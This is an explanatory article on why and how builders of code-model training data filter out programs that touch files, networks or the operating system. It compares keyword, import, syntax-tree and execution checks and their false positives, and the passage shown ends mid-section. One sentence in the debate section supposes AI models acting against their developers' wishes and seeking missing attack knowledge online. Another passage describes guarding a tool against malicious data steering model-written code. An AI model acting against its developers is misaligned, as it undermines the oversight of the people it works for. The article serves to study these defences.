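# Filtering File, Network and System Operations out of Code Training Data: Goals, Costs and Limits

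## What does it mean to filter operations out of code training data?

A code model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs. It learns from a code corpus, a collection of programs and text about programs, much of it from public sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. Before training, developers clean the corpus by removing duplicates and machine-generated files. Some also apply an operation filter, which removes every program that interacts with the file system, the network or the operating system, whatever the program's purpose.

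The operations being filtered are everyday ones. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus assembled for the StarCoder2 family of models, which included notebooks (documents that mix code, text and results) from the data science site Kaggle. It reports that a quarter of these notebooks loaded a table of data from a file. A filter that forbade reading files would have removed that quarter.

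Some dataset builders exclude programs that perform file, network or system operations because these programs are unsafe or awkward to run. Others exclude material because of what a model could learn from it. A good argument for one of these motives may not support the other at all.

### How a program reaches the outside world

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the computer's hardware. A program can do arithmetic and change data in its own memory without the kernel, but it cannot access the disk or the network card directly. To open a file, start another process or send data, for example, it has to send the kernel a request called a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

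Programmers usually make system calls through library functions, which are ready-made routines that make the calls for them. To delete a file in Python, for example, a programmer writes `os.remove(path)`. Python then calls a wrapper function in the system's C library, which copies the arguments into the right processor registers and makes the system call `unlink`. According to the manual page *unlink(2)*, the kernel removes the file's name from the file system, and it frees the space once no other name refers to the file and no running process has it open. If the kernel refuses the request, for instance because the program lacks permission to write to the directory, the call returns an error and the file stays where it is.

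Almost every program makes system calls. A Python interpreter has to request memory from the kernel and open its own library files before it can add two numbers. A filter that dropped every program that makes system calls would therefore leave almost nothing. Operation filters usually check the program's text for the names of library functions and modules instead.

### Three small programs

Three short Python functions will serve as examples throughout. The first computes the median of a list:

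```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

Another deletes log files (the running diaries that programs keep of their own activity) once they are older than 30 days:

```python
import os, time

def delete_old_logs(folder):
    cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 24 * 60 * 60
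    for name in os.listdir(folder):
        path = os.path.join(folder, name)
        if name.endswith(".log") and os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:
            os.remove(path)
```

And one fetches a weather report from a web address:

```python
from urllib.request import urlopen

def weather_report(address):
    with urlopen(address) as reply:
        return reply.read().decode()
```

What separates them is their side effects. A side effect is anything a program changes or reads outside its own inputs and return value, such as a file, a network connection or another process. (Textbooks often reserve the term for changes. For training data, reading matters as well, because a program that reads from outside can give a different answer each time.)

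The median function has no side effects, and it returns the same number for the same list on any machine and on any day. The log deletion function consists almost entirely of side effects. It reads the clock and the folder, removes files from the disk and returns nothing. The weather function leaves the user's files alone, but it contacts another computer, and its return value depends on what that computer sends back.

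Python's audit events reflect this difference. The *Audit events table* lists the named events that the standard interpreter raises as a program runs, so that monitoring software can track what it does. Log deletion triggers `os.listdir` and `os.remove`. The weather report triggers `urllib.Request`, `http.client.connect` and `socket.connect`. The median function triggers no file or network event.

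An operation filter would keep the median function and drop the other two, regardless of their purpose. Neither of those two is malicious, and a system administrator might well write both as routine work.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model on programming exercises that the model invents and solves itself. Its pipeline rejects programs that use any module on a list that includes `os.path` and `os.environ`. It would reject the log deletion function, which uses `os.path` twice. This kind of list is called a blocklist and permits everything it doesn't name, whereas an allowlist permits only what it names. A pipeline can apply either one with a static check, which inspects the program's text or syntax tree without running it.

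### Where code enters training

Whether this protects anyone depends on what the developers do with the program next. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of training as pretraining on vast amounts of code, then supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, then reinforcement learning, which commonly rewards programs that pass tests. Data made by running programs can be used in more than one of these stages.

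**Raw pretraining text.** Most code reaches a model as plain text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories for Codex, an early code model. OpenAI removed some files, such as those that looked machine-generated or had overlong lines, and trained on the remaining 159 GB. The scale has grown since. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that covers 370 programming languages and includes about 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of code that keeps each project's files together.

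During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, and nobody runs the programs in the data. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) says that code datasets typically treat code as "static strings". Training on `os.remove(path)` deletes no files, however often the call appears. Some raw text does contain the results of running code. Lozhkov and colleagues, for example, kept the saved outputs in one set of their notebooks, but each notebook's author had run the code long before.

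The danger of running a program therefore cannot justify filtering operations out of raw text. A developer who filters at this stage needs another reason, most obviously concern about what the model will learn. Large corpora keep a great deal of code that performs these operations. The training set for the largest StarCoder2 model includes about 10 million files of shell script, a language used mainly to give commands to the operating system.

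**Execution-derived data.** A program's text shows only indirectly what the program does, so some developers run programs and train on the results. These can be pairs of inputs and outputs, test results, or traces, which record the values of variables step by step. For `median([7, 1, 4])`, a trace would show `ordered` becoming `[1, 4, 7]`, then `middle` becoming 1, then the return value 4. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues made about 300,000 Python functions runnable by generating inputs for them, some with a language model and some with fuzzing, which automatically produces inputs in bulk. They collected more than 1.5 million runs to train on.

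Chen and colleagues pointed out that the intent of public programs is unknown, that some programs on GitHub are malicious, and that programs written by a model are often wrong. A wrong program can also do damage. For example, a faulty version of the log deletion function that compared the dates the wrong way round would delete the new logs and keep the old ones.

Code that changes files can also be hard to trace consistently. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs each file three times with the same random seeds and discards any file whose traces are empty or inconsistent. This removes roughly 75% of the files and leaves 1.3 million pairs of code and trace. The median function would pass easily. The log deletion function probably would not, unless something restored the folder between runs, because the first run would delete the old logs and leave none for the second to delete.

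**Instruction data** pairs requests with good answers, and the model learns from these pairs in supervised fine-tuning. For example, the request could be "Write a function that deletes log files older than 30 days", with the function above as its answer. A developer can train on this pair without running the code, but many prefer to check the answer first. The Qwen Team had a separate model act as a user, try out the proposed code or commands, and look at compiler output, runtime errors and changes in the environment to judge whether the answer had helped. Checking the example answer this way means running the function, which requires a folder where it can do no harm.

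A **reinforcement learning environment** is a task setting in which a model acts, often by running code, and trains on a score of the result. The score can be as simple as the share of tests that the model's program passes, which *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses in the code-writing part of its training. This kind of score suits the median function well. For log deletion, the test would have to check the folder afterwards to confirm that the old logs are gone and the recent ones are still there.

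Newer environments restrict the model far less. In the coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), the model has a single tool, which runs any shell command and returns the printed output, the error messages and the exit code (a number that indicates success or failure). The Qwen Team produced about 800,000 software engineering tasks, largely by adding bugs to existing projects and keeping the ones that the projects' tests caught.

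An operation filter can work in an environment like that of *Absolute Zero*, where the exercises are small, self-contained programs. It is hard to see how one could work for repairing a real project, since the model has to open files, change them and run a test program to get anything right.

### Filtering by operation, filtering by topic, and running in a sandbox

A topic filter discards documents about a particular subject, such as exploit writing (turning a software flaw into a way of breaking in), regardless of which operations they contain. Its purpose is to keep knowledge from the model, so it makes as much sense for raw text as for any later stage.

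A topic filter would normally keep all three example functions. Deleting old logs, for instance, is routine maintenance. But if the same function appeared in an article on how intruders erase their tracks, a topic filter would drop it along with the article, even though the code is identical. Code that prepares an attack, on the other hand, may only assemble a string of bytes, without using a file or a connection. An operation filter would keep that code, while a topic filter that worked as intended would remove it.

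A single cleaning step can filter by both topic and operation. The survey of code models mentions pattern rules for pretraining data that detect both known exploits, a topic criterion, and unsafe library functions, an operation criterion. Malware scanning resembles topic filtering because it identifies programs that match known harmful ones. Lozhkov and colleagues ran such a scan and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Scans of this type are not meant to catch housekeeping scripts like the log deletion function.

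A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach or damage, so a pipeline can keep and run a risky program instead of discarding it. Chen and colleagues wanted their sandbox for Codex to stop programs from modifying the host machine or network, installing themselves there permanently, accessing sensitive resources or sending data out. Inside a sandbox, the log deletion function still deletes files, but they are files put there for that purpose. The Codex sandbox blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment, so the weather report's request would fail and the pipeline would record an error instead of a forecast.

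| Function | Operation filter | Topic filter for exploit writing | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of a list | Keeps it | Keeps it | Runs it normally |
| Deletion of old logs | Drops it | Keeps it, unless the surrounding text is about break-ins | Runs it on files that do not matter |
| Weather report | Drops it | Keeps it | Runs it, but the request fails if the network is closed |

A pipeline can also combine these measures. *Absolute Zero* has its list of forbidden modules and also recommends a dedicated execution service to anyone who wants to run the programs more safely. However, a sandbox doesn't change what the model learns. A model that practises deleting logs in a sealed-off folder still learns how to delete files, and it can do so wherever somebody later gives it access.

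## Why do dataset builders exclude these programs?

Dataset builders may exclude programs that touch files, networks or the operating system for any of three reasons: to protect the machine that runs the code, to get the same output on every run without relying on an outside service, or to keep the model from learning harmful skills.

Papers on training data rarely explain this exclusion in detail, typically giving one sentence to the rule and half a sentence to the reason. Some builders probably lose this kind of code without having any rule against it.

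### Protecting the machine

In *Case2Code*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to take a few inputs and outputs of a hidden function and write a function that behaves the same way. To make these exercises, they sampled Python functions from the public GitHub corpus described in *The Stack* (2022), had a language model write example inputs, and ran each function to collect its outputs.

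They kept a function only if it passed a syntax check, took at least one argument, returned a value, and used neither third-party packages nor external input and output. The ban on external input and output is an operation filter, which they applied because it "avoids extra file or network operations that require a sophisticated sandbox". They still ran the remaining functions in a restricted Python environment for safety.

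Shao and colleagues excluded these programs as much to save effort as to avoid danger. A sandbox would also have protected the machine, but they wanted a simple interpreter that could run many functions quickly. With 64 processors, they ran and filtered about 2.3 million functions in about an hour, or roughly a tenth of a second of processor time per function. If every function had needed a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files) that took one second to set up, the set-up alone would have kept the same processors busy for about ten hours. That is significant extra time, though modest beside the 500 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run language models) the team used to generate inputs. The engineering work of building the sandbox may well have mattered more than the set-up time.

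The run reduced the set from 2.3 million functions to 1.3 million with usable inputs and outputs. This drop does not show how many functions the ban removed, because the pipeline also discarded functions whose output never changed or was very long.

Of the three example functions, only the median function passes every rule. The weather report function takes an argument and returns a value, so it fails only the ban on external input and output. The log deletion function fails an earlier rule because it doesn't return a value. Programmers write much system code for its effect on the machine, and it has little or nothing to return. Requiring a return value will therefore remove a lot of system code, whether or not anyone thinks it is dangerous.

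Safety also seems to be a concern in *Absolute Zero*, which pairs its list of forbidden modules with advice on safer ways to run code. But builders don't have to exclude programs just because they are dangerous to run. For *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to each programming task, along with tests for them. They ran the answers and tests in a sandbox, discarded the answers that failed, and chose one of the rest for each task.

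### Getting the same output every time

Suppose a model is being trained to predict what the weather function returns, and the pipeline ran the function on Monday and stored the reply as the correct answer. By Tuesday that answer is out of date, and if the weather service has closed down, nobody can check it. The log deletion function's result also depends on when it runs. If it runs today, it keeps a log that is 29 days old, but if it runs two days later, it deletes the same log.

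Tang and colleagues raise this concern about their test of how well models predict the printed output of programs that use libraries. They took their material from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks. To "ensure determinism and avoid environment-specific behavior", they searched each task and its solution for keywords that indicate randomness or file access and removed the tasks that matched, which left 241 test cases. Although they were building a test, the same reasoning applies to any training exercise with a stored answer.

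*REPOST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses keywords to drop functions associated with GPUs, cloud tasks and the like, because all its test scripts run in one container, which has "no access to GPUs or external services". It makes training tasks from real GitHub projects, where a function usually depends on other parts of the project. Getting a whole project to run is laborious, so a language model copies each function, with whatever it depends on, into a separate script and writes tests for it.

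This step yielded 17,448 functions from 851 of the 1,000 training projects and 1,043 functions from 139 of the 200 evaluation projects. These counts don't isolate the effect of the keywords, because the same step capped each project at 30 functions, and some projects may have had no suitable functions to begin with. The evaluation set lost about 30% of its projects and the training set 15%. The evaluation projects were newer, so more of them may have relied on GPUs and cloud services, but they may also just have been smaller. Later checks on whether the scripts ran, whether they matched the original code and whether they had adequate tests reduced the training set to 7,415 functions from 824 projects.

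Xie and colleagues told the language model to replace outside services with mocks, which are stand-ins that give prepared replies, and to write example files for functions that read from disk. Reading a file or contacting a service was therefore not enough to exclude code. The weather function could be kept this way, because a mock that always returns the same forecast would make its output as repeatable as the median function's. A GPU is harder to replace with a stand-in, which may be why the keywords targeted GPU code.

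*CODEI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats files differently. Li and colleagues trained models to reason about code in plain language by predicting a function's output from a given input, or finding an input that would produce a given output. To keep outputs deterministic, they say, they skipped every function that used randomness. They had a language model rewrite each program as a clean function without "non-essential elements", including code that reads or writes files, prints or draws.

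Such a rewrite might turn the log deletion function into one that takes a list of file names and ages and returns the names to delete. It would keep the 30-day limit and the check for `.log` but drop `os.remove`. A program can therefore stay in the data without its file, network or system operations. Li and colleagues say they removed these operations because they wanted the reasoning in the code and counted file handling as clutter. As a side effect, the outputs become repeatable.

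Other choices in the same pipeline also tend to exclude system code. Each function had to finish within five seconds, and every string in its input or output had to be shorter than 100 characters, a limit most weather reports would exceed. For one of their main sources, Li and colleagues used language models to sort files by type and removed those classed as "non-reasoning", which would probably include plain maintenance scripts. They collected about 810,000 files in total, and about 455,000 of them yielded 3.5 million exercises.

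### Losing system code without a rule against it

Dataset builders can also exclude these programs unintentionally. *CodeBoost* (2025), which uses code snippets for reinforcement learning, excludes snippets that fail to run, are very short or involve visualization. These criteria don't explicitly target file or network operations, but a snippet that opens a table on its author's laptop will crash on any machine without that table, and one that fetches a web page will crash without a network connection, so both are treated as broken code. Programs that load a file are common in the Kaggle notebooks discussed earlier, so the effect could be large in a corpus of that type.

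In *KodCode*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 447,000 programming problems with solutions and tests. To go beyond pure algorithms, they drew some problems from the documentation of Flask, a Python library for building web applications, and pandas, a library for working with tables. They kept a problem only if a language model could write a solution and tests for it, the solution passed, and the tests exercised every branch of the code. A solution that needs a live server will pass only if its tests supply a substitute for the server, so this requirement probably favours self-contained code too.

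Xu and colleagues worried that throwing out every problem that failed at the first attempt would create a related bias by leaving mostly easy ones. They therefore allowed up to ten attempts per problem, each with a new solution and new tests. Going from one attempt to five raised the average pass rate by more than 20%, with noticeable gains for documentation-based problems, among others. Builders can thus use more computation to keep awkward code.

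### Keeping harmful skills out of the model

The remaining goal, which is unrelated to running code, is to keep dangerous knowledge out of training. The case for this in a 2023 forum debate about AI risks was roughly that developers could train a small classifier to recognise material about attacking computers, such as write-ups of specific vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, ways around common defences, and attackers' tools. According to this argument, the classifier would not have to catch everything, because language models needed a lot of material on a subject to learn it well, and most users would never notice the gap. Specialists with a legitimate need, such as testers who break into systems with the owner's permission, could train narrower models.

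On this view, an attacker would then have to train a capable model from scratch, or obtain a finished model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and train it further. Either would take money, time and skill. The argument also applied to models that act against their developers' wishes, which would have to find the missing knowledge online or work it out on their own. That might give safety researchers more time.

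Critics replied that a model trained without security material will write insecure programs. Even if it warned users to choose a better tool for sensitive work, people in a hurry would ignore the warning, and a serious flaw in a program that faces the internet can give an attacker control of the whole computer. Supporters of the proposal answered that attackers and programmers need different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, and developers could keep that material in the training data, at least for code models. Programmers rarely need to know how attackers defeat the protections that compilers and operating systems add automatically.

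This defence is reasonable, but it leaves a difficult line to draw, because a good explanation of a common mistake also shows an attacker where to look. Another worry was that the proposal would distract people from models capable enough to learn hacking on their own. The debate offered only arguments about whether leaving material out lowers a model's ability to do harm, which needs to be tested by experiment.

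The proposal described a topic filter. The closest it came to ordinary system code was tentatively suggesting the removal of source code that attackers often target, such as the part of Linux that handles internet traffic, because of what an attacker could learn from studying it. It gave no reason to remove a script that deletes old logs or fetches a forecast. Shao and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Li and colleagues also do not mention harmful skills when they explain why they left operations out.

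### Malware scans in large corpora

If fear of harmful skills led builders to remove system code, the effect should show in pretraining corpora, where no one has to run the programs. The published accounts mostly describe a much narrower concern about malware. *The Stack* warns that people could use models trained on ransomware or other malware to build harmful applications. It adds that its builders had not fully scanned the corpus, so it might contain malicious code.

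Lozhkov and colleagues did scan the successor to that corpus for malware. They ran ClamAV, a free antivirus program, on source code, notebooks, proposed changes to projects, and discussions of bugs. They added signatures, the patterns a scanner uses to recognise known malware, and left out signatures with a high risk of false alarms. The scan removed about one file in 11,000.

The cleaning removed little ordinary system code. After duplicates were removed, the corpus held 10.7 million shell scripts, and 10.0 million of them reached the training set of the largest StarCoder2 model. For PowerShell, a language administrators use to manage Windows machines, the figures are 680,000 and 660,000. HTML files, by contrast, fell from 90 million to 5 million, because Lozhkov and colleagues wanted pages with enough visible text and limited how much HTML went into the mix. They also added the Linux kernel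 documentation, which explains in detail how the operating system works.

In *Granite Code Models*, Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024) at IBM took a similar approach with data covering 116 programming languages, some of it from the training set of the first StarCoder model. They used ClamAV to find and remove malware, but don't report how many files they lost. They did filter code with the model's behaviour in mind, but their concern was offensive language, so they counted hateful, abusive and profane words in each file and dropped the files that exceeded a threshold.

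A malware scan does little to meet the goals of the 2023 proposal, because it may find nothing to flag in a clear tutorial on breaking into a server. Lozhkov and colleagues also did not scan some sources, including documentation and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow.

More recent work offers finer tools. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes using a model to sort code files by purpose, with instructions that include a question about whether the code handles network requests. A builder could use such labels to drop all network code or to include more of it. The 2025 survey of code models mentions pattern rules for unsafe library functions, which suggests that some developers may already apply a form of operation filter to raw text, but it doesn't show how common this is.

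The best-documented reason for excluding these programs is that builders want repeatable outputs without relying on outside services. The evidence comes from data made by running code, which builders mostly use after the main pretraining run. Builders of this data also exclude programs to protect the machine that runs them, usually because they want to avoid the work of building a sandbox. Concern about harmful skills has led to malware scans and proposals for topic filters, but there is little sign that builders have decided to remove everyday file and network code for that reason.

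## How do the filters work, and what do they get wrong?

Dataset builders use four main methods to find programs that touch files, the network or the operating system: they match keywords, ban imports, inspect the syntax tree, or run the program and watch for changes. All four methods drop some programs that have no side effects (false positives) and keep some that have them (false negatives).

### Matching keywords

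The simplest filter is a text search that discards a program if it contains any string on a list. This takes almost no compute and works even on incomplete code.

In *CODEBENCHGEN*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) turned functions from GitHub into a coding benchmark and filtered them by keyword twice. They sampled 5,000 Python functions and removed any that contained keywords for input or output or lacked a valid link to their source file. That left 4,079, so the keyword search removed at most 921 functions, or 18%. A language model then adapted the rest to run in isolation and wrote tests for them. Before releasing the benchmark, they searched again for keywords that indicate destructive operations, such as killing a process or deleting a file.

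They published a list of 36 strings. Half of them mostly concern killing processes and deleting files, such as `os.kill`, `os.remove` and `rmtree`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The other half mostly cover ordinary file handling, such as `open(`, `.read(`, `os.path.` and `os.listdir(`. In *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2024) reused the list for another coding test and discarded any function that contained one of the strings, although they also ran the code in a sandbox.

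The median function contains none of these strings, so it stays. The log deletion function matches four: `os.listdir(`, `os.path.`, `os.remove` and `os.remove(`, the last of which is redundant. The list has no entry for network operations, but a plain text search still drops the weather function because the function matches two strings meant for files: `urlopen(` ends in `open(`, and the next line calls `.read()`. Many programmers would write the same function with the `requests` library, as `requests.get(address).text`, and that version matches nothing.

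False positives are easy to find. This function returns the ending of a file name, so `errors.log` gives `.log`:

```python
import os.path

def extension(filename):
    return os.path.splitext(filename)[1]
```

The filter drops any code that contains `os.path.`, even if the code only calls `os.path.split`, which splits a path string without accessing the disk.

Other harmless matches come from the names programmers choose. A program that models an electricity meter might have a method called `read` that returns a stored number, and `meter.read()` matches `.read(`. A call to `is_open()` matches `open(`, even if the function checks a shop's opening hours. A variable called `terminated` matches `terminate`, which is also on the list.

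The second search by Xie and colleagues may even have dropped programs that their language model had just made safe. The model sometimes replaced a file with a string that simulates it. If the adapted code called `.read()` on the simulated file, it would match the list without accessing the disk.

False negatives often come from library calls. For example, `pandas.read_csv(path)` loads a table from a file, but it matches none of the filter's strings as Zhu and colleagues print them. The code that opens the file is inside pandas, which the filter does not search.

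Xie and colleagues acknowledge that "the keyword list is not complete" and that code can still have side effects if it uses an unlisted operation or calls an outside library that performs a listed one. They found the list good enough for their own data, but noted that writing one may take specialist knowledge. A builder could add `read_csv`, but other libraries use different names for the same operation, and every broad string causes more false positives.

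### Banning imports

Python programs must import most modules before using them, so a filter can check only the import statements. It then won't wrongly flag names like `meter.read()` and `terminated`, but it treats everything in a module the same way.

In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) test whether models can work out what a hidden Python function does by trying inputs. To avoid side effects, they discarded every function that imported `os`, `sys`, `subprocess` (which starts other programs), `shutil` (which copies and deletes files and folders), `socket` or `requests` (both of which handle network connections). After further checks, they had about 3,900 functions for training and 741 for testing.

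*Absolute Zero* presents its list of 15 forbidden entries as a safety measure, but the list mixes several concerns. Some entries, such as `subprocess`, `os.path` and `os.environ`, involve the operating system. Others, such as `random`, `time` and `datetime`, are more likely to make outputs unrepeatable than to harm the machine. The list also bans `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which turn data or passwords into scrambled codes, perhaps because a model could hardly work out those codes by reasoning. No entry names a network module. The paper gives `shutil` as an example of a harmful package, but the published list omits it.

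*Absolute Zero* also includes its list in the instructions for inventing exercises, and a proposed program that fails the check receives the same −1 penalty as a badly formatted answer. Training therefore discourages the model from writing such programs, whereas a filter on a fixed corpus only removes examples.

The table applies the three published lists to the example functions, including both versions of the weather report. A function that passes a list may still fail a later step, for example because it cannot reach the network.

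| Function | Keywords of Zhu and colleagues | Modules of *Absolute Zero* | Modules of Ashok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of a list | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Deletion of old logs | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Weather report with `urllib` | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Weather report with `requests` | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Ending of a file name | Drop | Drop | Drop |

All three lists drop the function that finds a file's extension, even though it has no side effects, and each keeps at least one version of the weather report. The library `urllib` relies on `socket`, which Ashok and colleagues ban, but it imports `socket` in its own files, not in the function being checked.

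An import ban also misses operations that need no import. Python's `open` function, for example, is built in, and neither list of modules includes it. A function that reads a settings file with `open` and does nothing else suspicious would pass both.

Sometimes the import statements are missing. Programmers usually put them at the top of a file, so a pipeline that extracts single functions leaves them behind. When Wei and colleagues collected Python functions as starting material for *SelfCodeAlign*, they used a tool that infers the missing imports from the names in the code. A filter that checked the functions for imports before this step would have found nothing to ban.

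The strictest rule allows no imports. Wei and colleagues ended up with 248,934 functions and report that an earlier pipeline with this rule produced half as many. Most of the code this rule removes may well be harmless, since programmers also import modules for mathematics, dates and text.

### Inspecting the syntax tree

Before Python runs a program, it parses the text into a syntax tree, which records how the parts fit together. In the tree, `os.remove(path)` is a call to the attribute `remove` of the name `os`, with the name `path` as its argument. A filter that works on the tree can look for calls to a function named exactly `open`, so it won't confuse `open` with `urlopen` or `is_open`, or match a word in a comment. It can also connect a name to the import it came from, so ordinary differences in import style matter less.

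This makes finer rules possible. A builder could allow `os.path.splitext`, which only handles text, and refuse `os.path.getmtime`, which reads a file's last-modified time from the disk. Someone would have to sort the functions in each module and repeat the work when the module changes.

*SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a strict filter in a biology tool that runs small functions written by a language model. The prompts contain rows of the user's data, so a malicious data file could influence the code. The tool therefore checks the code's syntax tree before running it. It allows imports only from a short list and forbids references to `open` and certain other built-in functions, including those that run text as code. Outside function definitions, the code may contain only imports, so loading it runs none of the model's other statements.

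The tool then compiles the same tree it inspected instead of parsing the text again, so it runs exactly the code it checked. It also counts the functions it rejects, so its developers can notice when a prompt starts to produce mostly unusable code. Builders of training data could count rejections for each rule to see how much code it removes.

*SeqMaestro* says that these measures make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that only isolating the process would stop a determined adversary.

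The syntax tree doesn't always show whether code performs a file, network or system operation. For `meter.read()`, it shows that something named `read` is called on something named `meter`, but usually not whether `meter` is a file, a network reply or a model of an electricity meter. In Python, that often becomes clear only when the program runs. The tree of a short function also leaves out the code of the libraries it calls, so `pandas.read_csv` looks much like a call that only does arithmetic.

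Java makes some of this easier because programmers usually declare what type of object each variable holds. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) insert short, inactive fragments into published Java code to make it less useful to anyone who trains on it without permission. The fragments must not change what the program does, so the researchers use static rules to reject any that open a file or a socket, start a process or print text.

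Xiao and colleagues' rules also separate local changes from wider ones. A fragment may not write to a field or list element of an object from outside the fragment, and it may not call a method on such an object if the method's name begins with `set`, `put`, `add`, `remove` or `update`. The method rule still relies on names, so it will reject some harmless calls. Xiao and colleagues prune aggressively on purpose, because they need only a pool of short fragments and can replace any they reject. A dataset builder who adopted the same rules would lose a training example each time they wrongly rejected a fragment.

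### What an allowlist gains and loses

A blocklist lets through anything its builder forgot to list, while an allowlist keeps it out. If someone publishes a new library for sending files over a network, an allowlist will exclude it without an update. The builder of an allowlist also doesn't need the expertise to identify every dangerous operation, which Xie and colleagues found their list required.

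An allowlist reduces the variety of the training data. The finished test by Xie and colleagues has 1,931 examples that together use 293 libraries, 118 from Python's standard library and 175 from elsewhere. An allowlist would need all 293 entries to keep every example, and someone would have to check each library before adding it. A list of the 20 most common libraries would be much easier to write, but it would remove every program that used a rarer one, even if the program was harmless.

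A library on the allowlist can still open files. If a builder allows pandas for calculations on tables, the code can also call `read_csv` to read a file. An allowlist of individual functions would solve this but would be far longer. Built-in functions need no import, so an import allowlist needs a separate rule for `open`. This is why *SeqMaestro* combines the two kinds of list.

An allowlist suits a tool like this one, which can prompt the model for another function when it rejects one. It is less suited to a corpus meant to reflect how people program, because people also use rare libraries.

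### Running the program and watching for changes

The remaining method is to run the program and see what it does. This can reveal an operation hidden inside a library, which static checks tend to miss. The program needs to run in a sandbox, which can also block forbidden system calls.

Ashok and colleagues added a check of this kind after their import ban. They loaded each function in a sandbox, compared the contents of the working directory before and after, and discarded the function if a new file or folder had appeared. But loading a function defines it without calling it. If the log deletion function had passed the import ban, this check would have missed it, because the function deletes no logs until it is called.

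Comparing the directory before and after a call would catch more, but only with suitable inputs. The log deletion function changes nothing in an empty folder or one with only recent logs. Comparing file names would also miss a program that overwrites an existing file, and the weather report doesn't change any files. Python's audit events could help because they record many operations directly, rather than their after-effects.

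*Absolute Zero* instead checks whether a program is deterministic, meaning that any given input produces the same output on every run. The pipeline can't run a program infinitely many times, so it runs each one twice, a number chosen to save computation, and compares the results.

Two calls are a weak test, because a function that returned the result of a fair coin toss would pass half the time. With *n* calls, its chance of passing is 1/2^(*n*−1), so five calls would still let through one such function in 16. The weather report would probably pass too, because a forecast rarely changes between two requests made a moment apart.

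Comparing return values would not catch the log deletion function. Its second call has no old logs left to delete, but both calls return Python's empty value, `None`. Only the module list in *Absolute Zero* excludes this function.

*Absolute Zero* lists running the program as the first step of its validation and checking for forbidden modules as the second. If the software follows that order, the module check can keep a dangerous program out of the training data but can't protect the machine, because the program has already run.

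Running a program also reveals only the code that executes. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a model wrote a class for handling email and web addresses, with one method that opens a page in the user's browser. The model also wrote the tests but skipped the one for that method, commenting that it was not testable. Running those tests would not reveal the browser call, but a text search for `open(` would find it, which is a good reason to combine the methods.

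### How many harmless programs go for each malicious one

How much these mistakes matter depends on what the filter is for. Dropping the log deletion function is correct if a builder wants programs with repeatable outputs, but if the aim is to remove malicious code, it is a mistake to drop that function or almost anything else an operation filter catches.

Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000,000 functions, of which 300,000 touch files, the network or the operating system, and that 300 of these are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the 300,000, including 95% of the malicious ones, and flags none of the other 700,000.

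- **Functions discarded:** 0.95 × 300,000 = 285,000
- **Malicious functions among them:** 0.95 × 300 = 285
- **Harmless functions among them:** 285,000 − 285 = 284,715
- **Harmless functions lost for each malicious one:** 284,715 ÷ 285 = 999

The filter removes most of the malicious code but leaves fifteen malicious functions in the corpus. Only 0.1% of what it discards is malicious.

Catching more of the functions that touch the system does not improve this ratio, because only one in 1,000 of them is malicious. A filter that caught 99% of them would discard 297,000 functions, 297 of them malicious, which is still 999 harmless functions for each malicious one. False positives make the ratio worse. If the filter also dropped 2% of the 700,000 functions that don't touch the system, because of names like `meter.read()`, it would discard another 14,000 harmless functions and raise the ratio to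 about 1,050.

A filter that looks for signs of malice can do much better on this measure, even if it misses more malicious code. Suppose a malware scanner caught 60% of the malicious functions and wrongly flagged one harmless function in 10,000. It would remove 180 malicious functions and about 100 harmless ones. It would leave 120 malicious functions in place, compared with 15 for the operation filter, so a builder who cared only about removing malicious code might still prefer the operation filter.

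Malicious code may be rarer in practice than in this example. The malware scan in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov et al., 2024) removed only about 91 files per million. If 91 functions per million were malicious, instead of 300, the operation filter would discard about 3,300 harmless functions for each malicious one. This comparison is rough because the scan counted files, not functions, and probably missed some malware. Even if it missed nine out of ten malicious files, the filter would still discard about 330 harmless functions for each malicious one.

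## What abilities does a model lose when this code is missing?

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this question. Researchers would train two copies of the same model on equal amounts of code. For one copy, they would filter out the file, network and system programs and replace them with other code. They would then test both copies on ordinary system work, such as setting up a web server or repairing a broken build, and the difference in scores would measure the loss.

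The published evidence is indirect. One team trained a model on exercises that avoid outside resources, but tested it on problems that don't need any. Several other teams gave models extra practice in system work and measured the improvement. Their results make it likely that a filtered model would be worse at such work, but don't show how much worse.

### A restricted training set that scored slightly higher

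Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *SEMCODER*, wanted training data in which every program runs. They started with OSS-Instruct, in which a language model reads a snippet of real code and writes an exercise inspired by it, along with a solution. When they ran the 43,100 Python solutions in the published OSS-Instruct data, about 11,600 failed. Missing files caused 1,052 of the failures, and another 743 programs stopped with an error that usually means they were waiting for keyboard input.

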